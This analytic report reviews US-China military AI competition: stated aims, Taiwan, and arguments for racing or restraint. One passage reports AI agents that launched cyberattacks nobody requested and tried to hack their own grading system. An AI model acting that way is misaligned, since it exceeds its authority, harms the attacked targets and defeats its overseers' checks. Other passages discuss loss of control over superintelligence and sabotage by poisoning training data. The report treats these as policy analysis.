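The study's great strength is that it compares investment, patents, computing power and skilled workers as well as official texts. Its main weakness is that all three causes are present in both countries, so comparing the countries can hardly show which cause matters most. Technology also advances partly because governments pay for it, and they do so partly because they fear each other.

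Shkurti Özdemir calls the rivalry an "arms competition" rather than an arms race because neither state wants to start a war with the other in the short term. This conclusion depends heavily on how an arms race is defined. If a race requires a high risk of war, two states that didn't want to fight could double their arsenals every year and still not be racing.

Brown analysed speeches, government policies and think-tank reports to test whether the United States and China were in a security dilemma over AI. The test had four parts: whether both states seek security, whether they build up power to protect themselves against uncertainty, whether each reacts to the other, and whether the technology favours offence or defence. Brown found no security dilemma yet but thought one could emerge, because AI would probably soon favour the attacker.

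This evidence is much weaker because the sources end around 2019, before most of the documents discussed here, and because think-tank reports do not show what a government wants. The first part of the test is the hardest to apply, since an expansionist state would also describe itself as a security seeker.

The Belfer Center group compared the ethical principles for military AI in the United States, Britain, India and China. The first three use similar terms, such as reliability and responsibility, while China has endorsed only more general ideas, such as keeping AI safe and under control. But the group expects each country to apply the same words differently, and warns that their "thin stratum of agreement obscures more than it reveals". The comparison is good evidence of official vocabulary, but it did not cover practice, so it is poor evidence of how armies behave.

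### Why stated goals prove so little

A statement, like an arms purchase, is informative about a state's aims only if states with different aims would be likely to choose differently. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is expansionist, and that 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of expansionist states call their forces defensive. If the rival calls its forces defensive, the chance that it is expansionist falls only to 19 per cent.

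An open claim to a neighbour's land would be much more revealing. In an invented example, 40 per cent of expansionist states and 2 per cent of security seekers make such claims. Hearing one would raise the chance that a state is expansionist from 20 to 83 per cent, while hearing none would lower it only to 13 per cent. A rival can therefore learn much more from a threat than from a reassurance.

Talk of dominance can serve domestic purposes. Under Hegseth's memorandum, officials will base future funding mainly on how much each AI system is used and how much it helps. Pentagon analysts will also review the budgets of military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Commanders therefore have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible in terms of AI. A foreign analyst who counted mentions of AI in American documents would partly be measuring this incentive.

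Some of the people shaping these goals also have a commercial interest in them. Hegseth's study of future warfare, Project Meridian, is led by Elon Musk of SpaceX, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone maker Anduril. They are due to report in January 2027 on what the military lacks and how to fix it. Their advice may be good, but a call for more autonomous weapons would not show that the United States wanted to attack anyone.

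A statement's credibility also depends on its intended audience. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that American officials had long privately assured Chinese officials that they did not want to dominate China. The 2026 strategy made that assurance public. A public assurance is slightly more credible than a private one, because critics at home can attack it and journalists can quote it. But the strategy came out about two months before Trump's planned visit to Beijing, so the administration had an obvious reason to be polite.

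A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies saw a "significant softening" of American language but no sign that the United States had given up trying to contain China.

Stated aims also change quickly. In 2018 the first Trump administration made long-term competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main priority. In 2022 the Biden administration ranked competition with China first. By 2026 the Pentagon's strategy put defence of the American homeland and hemisphere first and no longer called China a strategic competitor. AI policy has changed just as fast. Biden signed an order on safe and trustworthy AI in 2023, and Trump revoked it in 2025.

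Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, yet the American documents from those years differ, so knowing who leads a country is not enough to predict its stated aims. China's leader did not change in those years either. The difference probably has more to do with Trump's diplomacy and choice of advisers than with any change in what China's government wanted.

### Money, doctrine and named targets

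Some parts of these texts are harder to fake because acting on them costs money or commits forces to a particular task. Promising not to dominate China requires no spending, but a defence along the First Island Chain requires bases, weapons and agreements with allies, and observers can check whether they appear. Missiles and drones that sink an invasion fleet are also less useful for occupying China than landing ships and a large army. If the United States bought mainly such missiles and drones, its purchases would support its claims about its aims.

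Lists of planned equipment can also indicate a state's aims. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes guidance that the US Army issued the day after Hegseth's speech. The guidance calls for faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and other long-range weapons, reconnaissance systems, supply boats and breaching machines. Breaching machines clear mines and obstacles so that troops can advance, which makes them more useful to an attacker than to a defender. But an army that had to win back an ally's lost territory would need them too, and supply boats would help a force defending islands. The list is better evidence of American aims than the word "dominance", but it is still consistent with more than one aim.

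Budgets and laws show how much a government will give up for a stated goal. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command established by 1 October 2027. The president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Vincent (2026) reported in early December that the project's leaders had set deadlines, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* adds that they plan to choose a candidate for commander by early January, but that support in Congress is doubtful.

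The money is doubtful too, because most of it is in a separate spending package that by December appeared unable to advance. If Congress rejects both the package and the new powers, U.S. leaders will still talk about dominance, but foreign governments will have less reason to plan as though the United States were about to achieve it.

Some of the most informative material is secret. Hegseth's memorandum refers to special initiatives in classified annexes, which may name the targets and rivals that the public text leaves out. China publishes far less than the United States about its military budgets and plans, and has no legislature that argues with its generals in public. This is part of the reason that anyone who compares the two countries' published texts will find more evidence of American ambition.

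## Whether China and the United States are status-quo powers

American documents contain more open talk of dominance than Chinese ones. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025), an article in *International Security*, uses that contrast as part of its case that Washington misjudges China, and concludes that China is a status-quo power. If that conclusion is right, the third premise of the four-step argument, that a given power faces no expansionist rival or only a weak one, holds for the United States with respect to China. The premise fails if the article's critics are right, because neither side thinks China is weak.

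### What Chinese leaders say

Kang and colleagues used software to analyse 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping and other senior officials. The articles came from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and *Qiushi*, a magazine that publicises party policy. The researchers concentrated on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". According to a review on the Sinica podcast's website, "struggle" in these texts mostly refers to problems at home such as corruption and poverty, although the word sounds warlike in English.

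*What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter version in *Foreign Affairs*, gives more of the counts. The phrase about the rising East has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. Xi referred to the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, most often in connection with cooperation. Kang and colleagues examined 290 speeches by Xi and two foreign ministers and found no wish for China to become a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

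They conclude that China's aims are clear, long-standing and limited. Its leaders care about the party's hold on power, their borders, foreign trade, and control of Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Most of these concerns go back to the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), and they have not grown as China has become richer and stronger.

China's conduct is better evidence than its speeches, because giving up land is a sacrifice. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height and China now covers 9.42 million, but it does not ask Mongolia, Russia or its other neighbours to return the lost territory. In the 1960s it gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby to settle its border with North Korea. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000.

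Lai (2025), in *China's Historical Statecraft*, attributes one of these silences to Beijing's desire for stable relations with Moscow. Beijing says little about the north-eastern land China ceded to Russia, but since the 2010s it has pressed its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea by appealing to imperial glory and colonial humiliation. This explanation is less reassuring because Beijing could revive its claim to the ceded land if relations with Moscow broke down.

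### The replies

*International Security* published four replies in the summer of 2026. In one, Gruffydd-Jones (2026, *Correspondence*) objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but added that they are at least what the party wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that the leaders may believe something else.

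*What Does China Want?*, a Pekingnology newsletter post that reprints the article's introduction, offers a better defence. It argues that when a government teaches 1.4 billion people that it rejects hegemony, seeking hegemony later becomes politically difficult. This is plausible for a war against Vietnam, for example, but such teaching would do little to restrain a war over Taiwan, since Chinese citizens also learn that Taiwan is already theirs.

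Two other critics, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, point out in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*, that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks Washington. In December 2025, for example, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "a certain major power" of using might to wreck universal principles.

Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in Obama's White House, quotes Chen's remark in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, a survey of Chinese writing. He also reports a steep fall in references to "American decline" in official Chinese outlets. Hass explains that most Chinese observers still believe the United States is in decline, but Beijing may have toned down its language to avoid provoking Trump. Counts of such phrases therefore partly reflect diplomatic caution, not only what Chinese observers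 believe.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, argued in an earlier book that Beijing was pursuing a long-term strategy to "displace the United States as world leader". In reply to Kang and colleagues, he accuses them of selecting evidence and of treating silence about ambitions as proof that there are none, according to Minran Liu's summary in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*. Liu, who teaches international relations in Queensland, also asks what evidence would persuade the hawks that they were wrong if Chinese weapons, anger at American deployments and even fear of containment all count as signs of ambition.

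The most damaging point in the correspondence, made by Doshi and colleagues, is that even if China's goals have not changed, its operational tempo and tolerance for risk have risen with its capabilities, as clashes with its neighbours show. The age of a Chinese claim makes little difference to a fisherman facing the coastguard ship that enforces it. Kang and colleagues could therefore be right about China's aims but wrong to call the American build-up in the Pacific unnecessary.

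Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, fears that China's aims would grow after a success. He has written that if China subdued Taiwan, the Philippines would be a natural next target and Vietnam might be another. Speeches given before any such success can't show whether he is right. China's border treaties with Vietnam are evidence against his view, though a treaty with a weaker neighbour is easy to break.

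Hass takes a position between the two camps, arguing that Beijing wants to remove the liberal parts of the international order, such as the promotion of human rights and democracy, while keeping the parts that benefit it. Hass says Beijing also wants other countries to defer to its territorial claims and expects Washington to become more cautious in supporting its allies as the military balance evens out. Most of this is revisionist but not expansionist, though the territorial claims might be both.

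### Taiwan

According to ASPI's *China's plans for Taiwan*, the Dutch had a colony on Taiwan from 1624, the Spanish briefly had one in the north, and the Ming loyalist Koxinga set up a regime there in 1662. The Qing annexed the island in 1683, made it a separate province in 1887 and ceded it to Japan in 1895. Britain and the United States agreed at Cairo in 1943 that China should have it back. The Republic of China took over in 1945, lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and has governed from Taipei ever since, so the People's Republic has never ruled the island.

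Scholars disagree about why the Qing dynasty annexed Taiwan in 1683. Kang and colleagues describe the annexation as closing a frontier to manage trade and suppress piracy, not as a conquest. But *The Real Reason for How Taiwan Became Chinese* (Jackson School of International Studies, 2025) gives mainly strategic reasons. A rebel regime on Taiwan had attacked the mainland, and the Kangxi emperor feared that any hostile regime there could threaten the empire's richest provinces. No earlier dynasty based in China had formally controlled the island.

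Some critics consider the history irrelevant. Miles Yu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that if past rule determined sovereignty, China would have to account for its own long periods under Mongol and Manchu rule. Yu thinks sovereignty depends on international law and self-determination, and that Taiwan's 23 million people have made clear that they reject Communist rule.

Each government involved can therefore say that it is defending the status quo. Beijing holds that Taiwan is legally part of China, so it regards a declaration of independence as a change to the status quo. Taipei says the same of unification against the will of Taiwan's people, because it holds that the island governs itself and that only its people can decide its future. Washington takes no official position on the outcome but rejects the use of force to reach it.

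Kang and colleagues reach their classification partly by accepting Beijing's view of which territory is Chinese. They count Taiwan among the parts of China that "the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese", which overstates what diplomats have conceded. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Chinese state media quoted him as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* explains that this is a long-standing American position, distinct from endorsing China's claim and from opposing independence, which Beijing has asked Washington to do.

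Kang and colleagues also argue that Chinese leaders would want Taiwan even if it had no military or economic value. They offer this as reassurance, because a claim based on national history need not extend to other places. But Beijing has never renounced using force against Taiwan, so a reader can accept nearly all of their evidence and still classify China as expansionist towards Taiwan and a status-quo power towards Vietnam, Mongolia and most of its other neighbours.

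Conquering Taiwan would also be a poor way for China to make itself safer. The Lowy Institute's *After annexation* argues that ruling a rich liberal democracy by force would burden the Chinese state for decades. That burden makes fear a less convincing motive for an invasion, but it also gives Beijing a strong reason not to invade.

### What American intelligence expects

In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification (Reuters, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). The agencies think Beijing would prefer to gain control of Taiwan without force. They also believe Chinese officials see a landing as extremely difficult and likely to fail (Liang, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

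A few months earlier the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The two judgments are compatible because the Pentagon's is about capabilities and the other is about plans. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in consecutive sentences that China is building a force that could seize Taiwan and that it probably prefers to create the conditions for peaceful unification (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). "Peaceful" here includes coerced unification, in which Taiwan's government gives in because it expects to lose a war.

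The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates China's strategy towards Taiwan. In November a US congressional advisory commission warned that the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. The commission expects Beijing to test whether it can steer Taiwan's elections in 2026 and 2028 towards unification. It thinks China may restrict shipping or blockade the island if that fails.

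China's purchases are more informative than these forecasts. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) lists civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for moving troops ashore without a port, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force. Any country worried about American bombers might harden its air bases, but the modified ferries have few uses except a landing, and China has paid for them over many years. They are good evidence that Beijing wants the option of invading, but weaker evidence that it has decided to invade, because a threat meant to make Taipei negotiate also needs to look real.

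### The South China Sea

China marks its claim to most of the South China Sea with a "nine-dash line", which runs close to the coasts of Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia. The line is older than the People's Republic. Kang and colleagues trace it to an official eleven-dash map from 1948, and perhaps to another map from 1935. In the 1950s the Communist government dropped the two dashes in the Gulf of Tonkin, apparently as a gesture to North Vietnam. Kang and colleagues infer that Beijing cares less about the sea than about Taiwan and may compromise on how to manage it.

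M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, attributes China's stubbornness in the South China Sea more to the waters' rising strategic value than to history, according to Probe International's *China "Going Out"* (2024). More than a fifth of world trade crosses the sea, and data cables and possibly large reserves of oil and gas lie beneath it. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that China's claims rest on revisionist history rather than law. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for Chinese historic rights inside the nine-dash line, and Beijing rejected the ruling.

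Whether China has expanded here depends on what one measures. Its claim is no larger than in 1948, and slightly smaller. Its control is much greater, because it has built military outposts on disputed islands and uses them to press its neighbours. (Several of those neighbours have also enlarged and fortified islets, though China is by far the strongest of them.)

If Fravel is right, China wants these waters partly to protect its trade and coast, a motive closer to Britain's for keeping buffers around India than to greed. Taiwan is the opposite case, because Beijing would claim the island even if it did nothing for China's safety.

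### The United States

In Asia, the United States fits the description of a status-quo power fairly well. It claims no land there, and it arms Taiwan to prevent a change by force. Dodge and Hochberg see China as the side that wants to change the world order. They criticise the 2026 National Defense Strategy for promising "a decent peace" that China could live under, because Washington can't decide that for China. A weakness in their argument is that the existing order suits the United States because it leads that order, so its wish to preserve the order is weak evidence of what it would do where it saw a chance to gain.

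The United States' conduct outside Asia gives more reason to doubt that it is a status-quo power. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using military force to gain control of the Panama Canal and Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and talked of making Canada the 51st state. In January 2026 he said he would not use force to take Greenland, though he still wanted to own it. That month American forces seized Venezuela's president in a raid on Caracas, and at the end of February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

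The American attacks on Venezuela and Iran used force against governments but did not annex territory. Trump's demand for Greenland is closer to the definition of expansion. He gave security as the reason, but the United States already had a base there and a treaty with Denmark that allowed it a large military presence, so security hardly explains why he wanted ownership. If claiming Taiwan and refusing to renounce force makes China expansionist, then the American position on Greenland was also expansionist for about a year. China has spent more on its claim, building ferries and landing equipment, whereas Trump's threats were mostly talk.

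Kang and colleagues add that leading Democrats and Republicans both speak of American primacy, and report finding no equivalent in Chinese party texts. Such talk gives a weaker power reason to worry, even though it does not make the United States expansionist.

Chinese writers worry mainly about containment. In Hass's survey, the scholars Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng call the United States China's "top strategic threat", and leaders regard it as the only country with both the means and a possible motive to stop China's rise. Chen Yixin complains of a power that keeps "quitting groups and tearing up agreements". A research institute linked to Chen's ministry says that the liberal order has already collapsed. These accounts portray the United States as a declining hegemon that breaks its own rules to keep its place, almost the opposite of how Dodge and Hochberg see it. The writers depend on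 the party's approval, so their agreement with one another is not independent evidence. But they can point to American policy. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI computing in overseas data centres.

The two leaders used softer language at the summit itself, agreeing to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University describes such language as "process management", a way to keep disputes from turning into crises. It does not commit either government to a position on who owns disputed territory.

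### Fear, greed or both

Glaser's 2024 article *Fear Factor* is the most useful guide to telling a frightened rival from an expansionist one. Its argument implies that a rival is greedy if it would behave aggressively even when certain that its adversary wanted only security, and insecure if feeling less safe would make it more aggressive. A state can be both, and Glaser thinks that Russia and China probably are.

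No state can make a rival certain that it is safe, but the circumstances of China and the United States come close. An ocean separates them, both are very large, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, so neither has much reason to fear invasion. If they cared only about safety, they should find it easy to avoid military competition. Glaser concludes that the trouble comes from East Asia, particularly Taiwan.

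The standard remedy for a security dilemma, buying plainly defensive weapons, also fails in Taiwan's case. Mines and short-range missiles on the island could not threaten Shanghai, but they would still alarm Beijing because they would make it safer for Taiwan to declare independence and harder for China to coerce it. Glaser therefore describes the situation as a dispute over the political status quo, made worse by security-dilemma dynamics, rather than a security dilemma in the strict sense. He sees only bad options for the United States. It can strengthen Taiwan's defences and frighten China, or end its commitment to Taiwan and perhaps invite an invasion.

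Buying more arms than defence requires is an unreliable sign of greed, because governments can disagree about how much a state needs. In Glaser's example, Obama moved more forces to Asia, and American officials saw this as a response to China's growing strength. Chinese officials thought the United States already had plenty of forces there, so they took the move as hostile.

American intelligence agencies report that China wants the ability to seize Taiwan, but also that it is building up its power partly to fend off threats. According to Liang's summary, the agencies think Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence, would make the United States more willing to start a fight in a crisis. A government with no ambitions beyond its borders could reasonably have the same fear.

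### The comparison with Japan

Dodge and Hochberg compare China with interwar Germany, which broke the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles. Interwar Japan looks like a closer match because it was an Asian power that wanted equal status, resented American strength in the western Pacific, and was both greedy and afraid. China's rhetoric also resembles Japan's. A commenter on the Pekingnology post recalled that imperial Japan justified its "co-prosperity sphere" as resistance to Western imperialism, and that aggressive powers often spoke of recovering lost territory. Chinese statements against hegemony therefore do not prove that China is restrained.

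The comparison is weak in other respects. Japan's army officers dragged their government into Manchuria, while Xi has consolidated his power over the Chinese state. Japan depended on American oil, whereas China got through the oil shock of the Iran war without a major change of policy, which Hass attributes to its reserves, varied suppliers and renewable energy. Japan had an empire before it took Manchuria, but the People's Republic has fought no large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it withdrew within weeks.

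The other big difference is that Japan's admirals expected the United States to outbuild them, which is why they attacked when they did. China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a consultancy's study described in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026), and most Chinese commentators expect American power to keep shrinking. Leaders who believe this can wait. They might stop believing it, since Hass also lists an ageing population, heavy local debt and slowing growth among China's problems. If they decided that Taiwan was slipping out of reach, they would have much the same reason as Japan to act early.

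## Whether a status-quo power should speed up or hold back

A government that is sure it wants nobody else's territory can still have good reasons to hurry with military AI. Anyone taking the last step of the four-step argument, from what states want to how fast they should go, therefore has to weigh those reasons against the drawbacks of hurrying.

### Reasons to hurry

A state might speed up military AI to conquer another state, to deter an attack, to guard against a surprise or to gain leverage in negotiations. A status-quo state lacks only the first of these motives. Its need for deterrence depends on its rival's aims, and it may even need more arms than an expansionist rival does.

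Surprises can come from companies as well as rival governments. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had not yet released. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. A defence ministry would want early warning of such a capability even if all its neighbours were friendly, because criminals might also get it. But it could get that warning from research and testing without fielding weapons, so the wish for insurance against surprise is a reason to speed up only that work.

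Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on AI safety if it protects its lead in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would also gain commercially from that policy. President Harding similarly used the American shipbuilding programme as leverage in 1921, but he was willing to scrap the ships. A lead wins concessions only if the leading state will give some of it up, and a government that has spent heavily to get ahead may not want to.

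| Reason to accelerate | Does it disappear if the state itself is content? | Does it disappear if the state knows its rival is content? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Yes | No |
| Deterrence | No | Yes, for as long as the rival stays content |
| Insurance against surprise | No | Partly; the rival's government may change, and other groups may attack |
| Bargaining strength | No | Partly; the two may still disagree about trade or rules |

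Everyday benefits, such as better logistics, are another reason to adopt a technology, and they have little to do with anyone's aims.

### What haste costs

A status-quo power that speeds up can frighten a rival into speeding up too, or into attacking while it still can. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China and Russia would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to their nuclear deterrents. They might use hackers or conventional weapons to attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game about such a race, the players who were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader. War games are weak evidence of what governments would do, but Japan reasoned similarly when it decided to attack the United States in 1941.

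A state can also alarm its rival without building a weapon. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao lists American export controls, investment screening and company blacklists alongside Washington's talk of "winning the AI race". Xiao traces these measures to American fear of losing global leadership.

Another risk is unreliable weapons. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, warned that military AI would have more and worse accidents under pressure and with little information. A system on high alert might misidentify a routine incident as an attack and respond automatically. American and Chinese nuclear forces still required a human decision at the time, but the defensive systems on some warships did not. Even systems that work properly could fight too fast for people to follow, which Chinese scholars call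 a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021).

The worst possible outcome is that people lose control of the AI altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

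Racing may also lead officials to accept more of this danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that leaders afraid of falling behind might tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more. A state's peaceful aims don't make its software safer, and they reassure a rival only if it believes them.

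### Going as fast as possible

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to accept these costs. They argue that China's aims are plainly revisionist, that it would cheat on any agreement, and that nobody could catch it cheating. In their view, Beijing favours AI arms control because it is behind in chips and leading models, so it gains if everyone slows down. They also expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty while Chinese officials quietly ignore it.

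They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to keep chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people from China, and to develop their own AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs could last five to ten years, but admit that enforcement is poor. In a review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, for example, Reuters found at least 11 organisations trying to rent restricted American chips through the cloud. (An AI model wrote most of the passage that contains this evidence, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose.)

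Denying China chips requires knowing where chips go, and an inspector would need to know this first too. If smuggling makes inspections hopeless, it also weakens export controls. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Washington can refuse to sell a chip without Beijing's consent, whereas an inspector needs Beijing's permission to enter. That is a real advantage, but it supports denying China chips rather than rushing American weapons into service, since a government could reject every treaty and still test its own systems thoroughly.

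The historical evidence for the claim that China would always cheat comes from treaties with Weimar and Nazi Germany and with the Soviet Union. The Washington naval treaty fits the claim less well, because Japan stayed within the treaty's limits for more than a decade, until different people took charge of its navy. Japan's compliance depended on who governed it, so the claim about China needs more support than a list of past violations.

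This position depends on the rival's aims more than any other position does. If China wanted only security, an American sprint and chip blockade would give it good reason to fear the United States and speed up its own programmes. If China does want to take Taiwan by force, the United States has a strong reason to arm, but Fearon's model suggests that this reason lasts only until an attack no longer looks worthwhile to China.

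President Trump also rejects a slowdown, but says less about what China wants. He argues that the United States is ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American export controls rest partly on a similar belief, that whoever first builds something like AGI will turn it to strategic advantage. Anyone who believes this has a reason to race against any capable rival, because even one content with the status quo might be tempted by an advantage that large.

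### Holding back

Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because otherwise nobody would need to race for it, but they conclude that states should hold back. An AI able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to keep rivals from catching up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

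They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which has the same order of preferences as the stag hunt that Jervis described. In a trust dilemma, a state would rather have nobody race than race alone. Many advocates of racing treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which that preference is reversed.

| Outcome for a state | Rank in a trust dilemma | Katzke and Futerman's value | Rank in a prisoner's dilemma |
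|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | Best | 10 | Second |
| It races alone | Second | 2 | Best |
| Both race | Third | 1 | Third |
| Only the rival races | Worst | 0 | Worst |

(Their own table is unclear about which state gets the 2 and which the 0, but only this reading fits their description.)

The payoffs in a trust dilemma determine how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine, about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an agreement could survive quite poor inspections.

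As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the choice depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. In Katzke and Futerman's numbers, being left behind is only slightly worse than both states racing. If its payoff were −50 instead of 0, a state would need to be at least 86 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. A government that put the chance of restraint at 80 per cent should therefore hold back under the original payoffs but race under the altered ones, even though neither state's aims have changed.

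Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears superintelligence might build it anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. To change their minds, an agreement with China would have to cut the 20 per cent chance to below 10, which is much less demanding than making Chinese cheating impossible.

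Katzke and Futerman assume that states want above all to survive, and they acknowledge that they don't argue for this. They adopt the assumption because advocates of racing usually say that America must protect itself, not that it should seek hegemony. A hawk who thinks China wants conquest can reject the assumption but may still have to accept their conclusion. Conquest is worth little to a ruler who has lost control of the conquering army, so under their payoffs even an expansionist state would prefer that nobody raced unless winning alone added more than 8 to its payoff of 2.

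A later case for restraint relies less on theory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They note that Washington has allowed some sales of H200s, a powerful type of AI chip, to China, which would be odd if the United States were in an all-out race. They fear that American talk of a race could make China start one. The evidence about China depends on what China chooses to show, and from outside, a secret programme would look much the same as no programme until it needed very large data centres.

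Rendall and colleagues also respond to those who want the United States to gain a lead and then use the extra time to work on safety. This plan would work only if China let America pull ahead without attacking, and if the American government then slowed down. They prefer joint research on controlling AI, because it raises the chance that whoever develops the technology first will know how to control it. An expansionist government wants controllable AI as much as any other, so this proposal requires very little trust. But better control would also make an aggressor's weapons more useful to it.

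Katzke and Futerman's argument concerns only superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, and they leave autonomous drones and cyberweapons to separate agreements. So their argument gives a government no reason to stop improving a drone's ability to recognise tanks.

### Deterring while limiting the rest

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a voluntary halt, which they think nobody could verify, and an American dash for a monopoly. They believe the great powers already deter each other through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that seems about to win total dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the project's training data or damage its chips, then hack its cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Building the data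 centre underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hacking.

The threat of sabotage can deter greedy and frightened states alike, so a government need not know which kind it faces. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states compete to protect themselves rather than to dominate, but their plan could work without that assumption. A more serious problem is that an expansionist state could use sabotage too. It might cripple a neighbour's purely defensive project and claim that the project had looked like a bid for dominance.

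Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think a government might take the risk, however, if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. They are also unsure that cyberattacks alone could stop a large project. If sabotage is unreliable, a state may gamble that its rivals will hesitate.

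Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States move quickly on ordinary weapons. They want it to adopt AI-enabled weapons, make its own drones and chips, and bring AI carefully into command systems. Someone following their strategy could therefore speed up most of what this report defines as military AI while trying to prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence.

Amodei's plan of September 2026 also combines restraint with staying ahead. AI companies would first give independent evaluators working inside them the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei would not halt development, but he thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

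The United States can slow AI development only as much as its lead allows. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei made an earlier version of this argument in 2025 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. To protect the lead, he would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and guard against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

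*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives two reasons for keeping China behind. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they didn't, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. The first reason would hold even if China had no expansionist aims, because losing control of AI could be as dangerous to other countries as a deliberate attack. The second depends on whether China would use its military power this way, which Amodei assumes here.

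Bauschard agrees that America needs drones to match China's, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country may have the best model while the other has more factories, more robots or better cyber defences. Drones also need minerals, engineers and supply lines, which AI benchmarks don't measure. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might prompt Beijing to act against Taiwan before it lost the chance.

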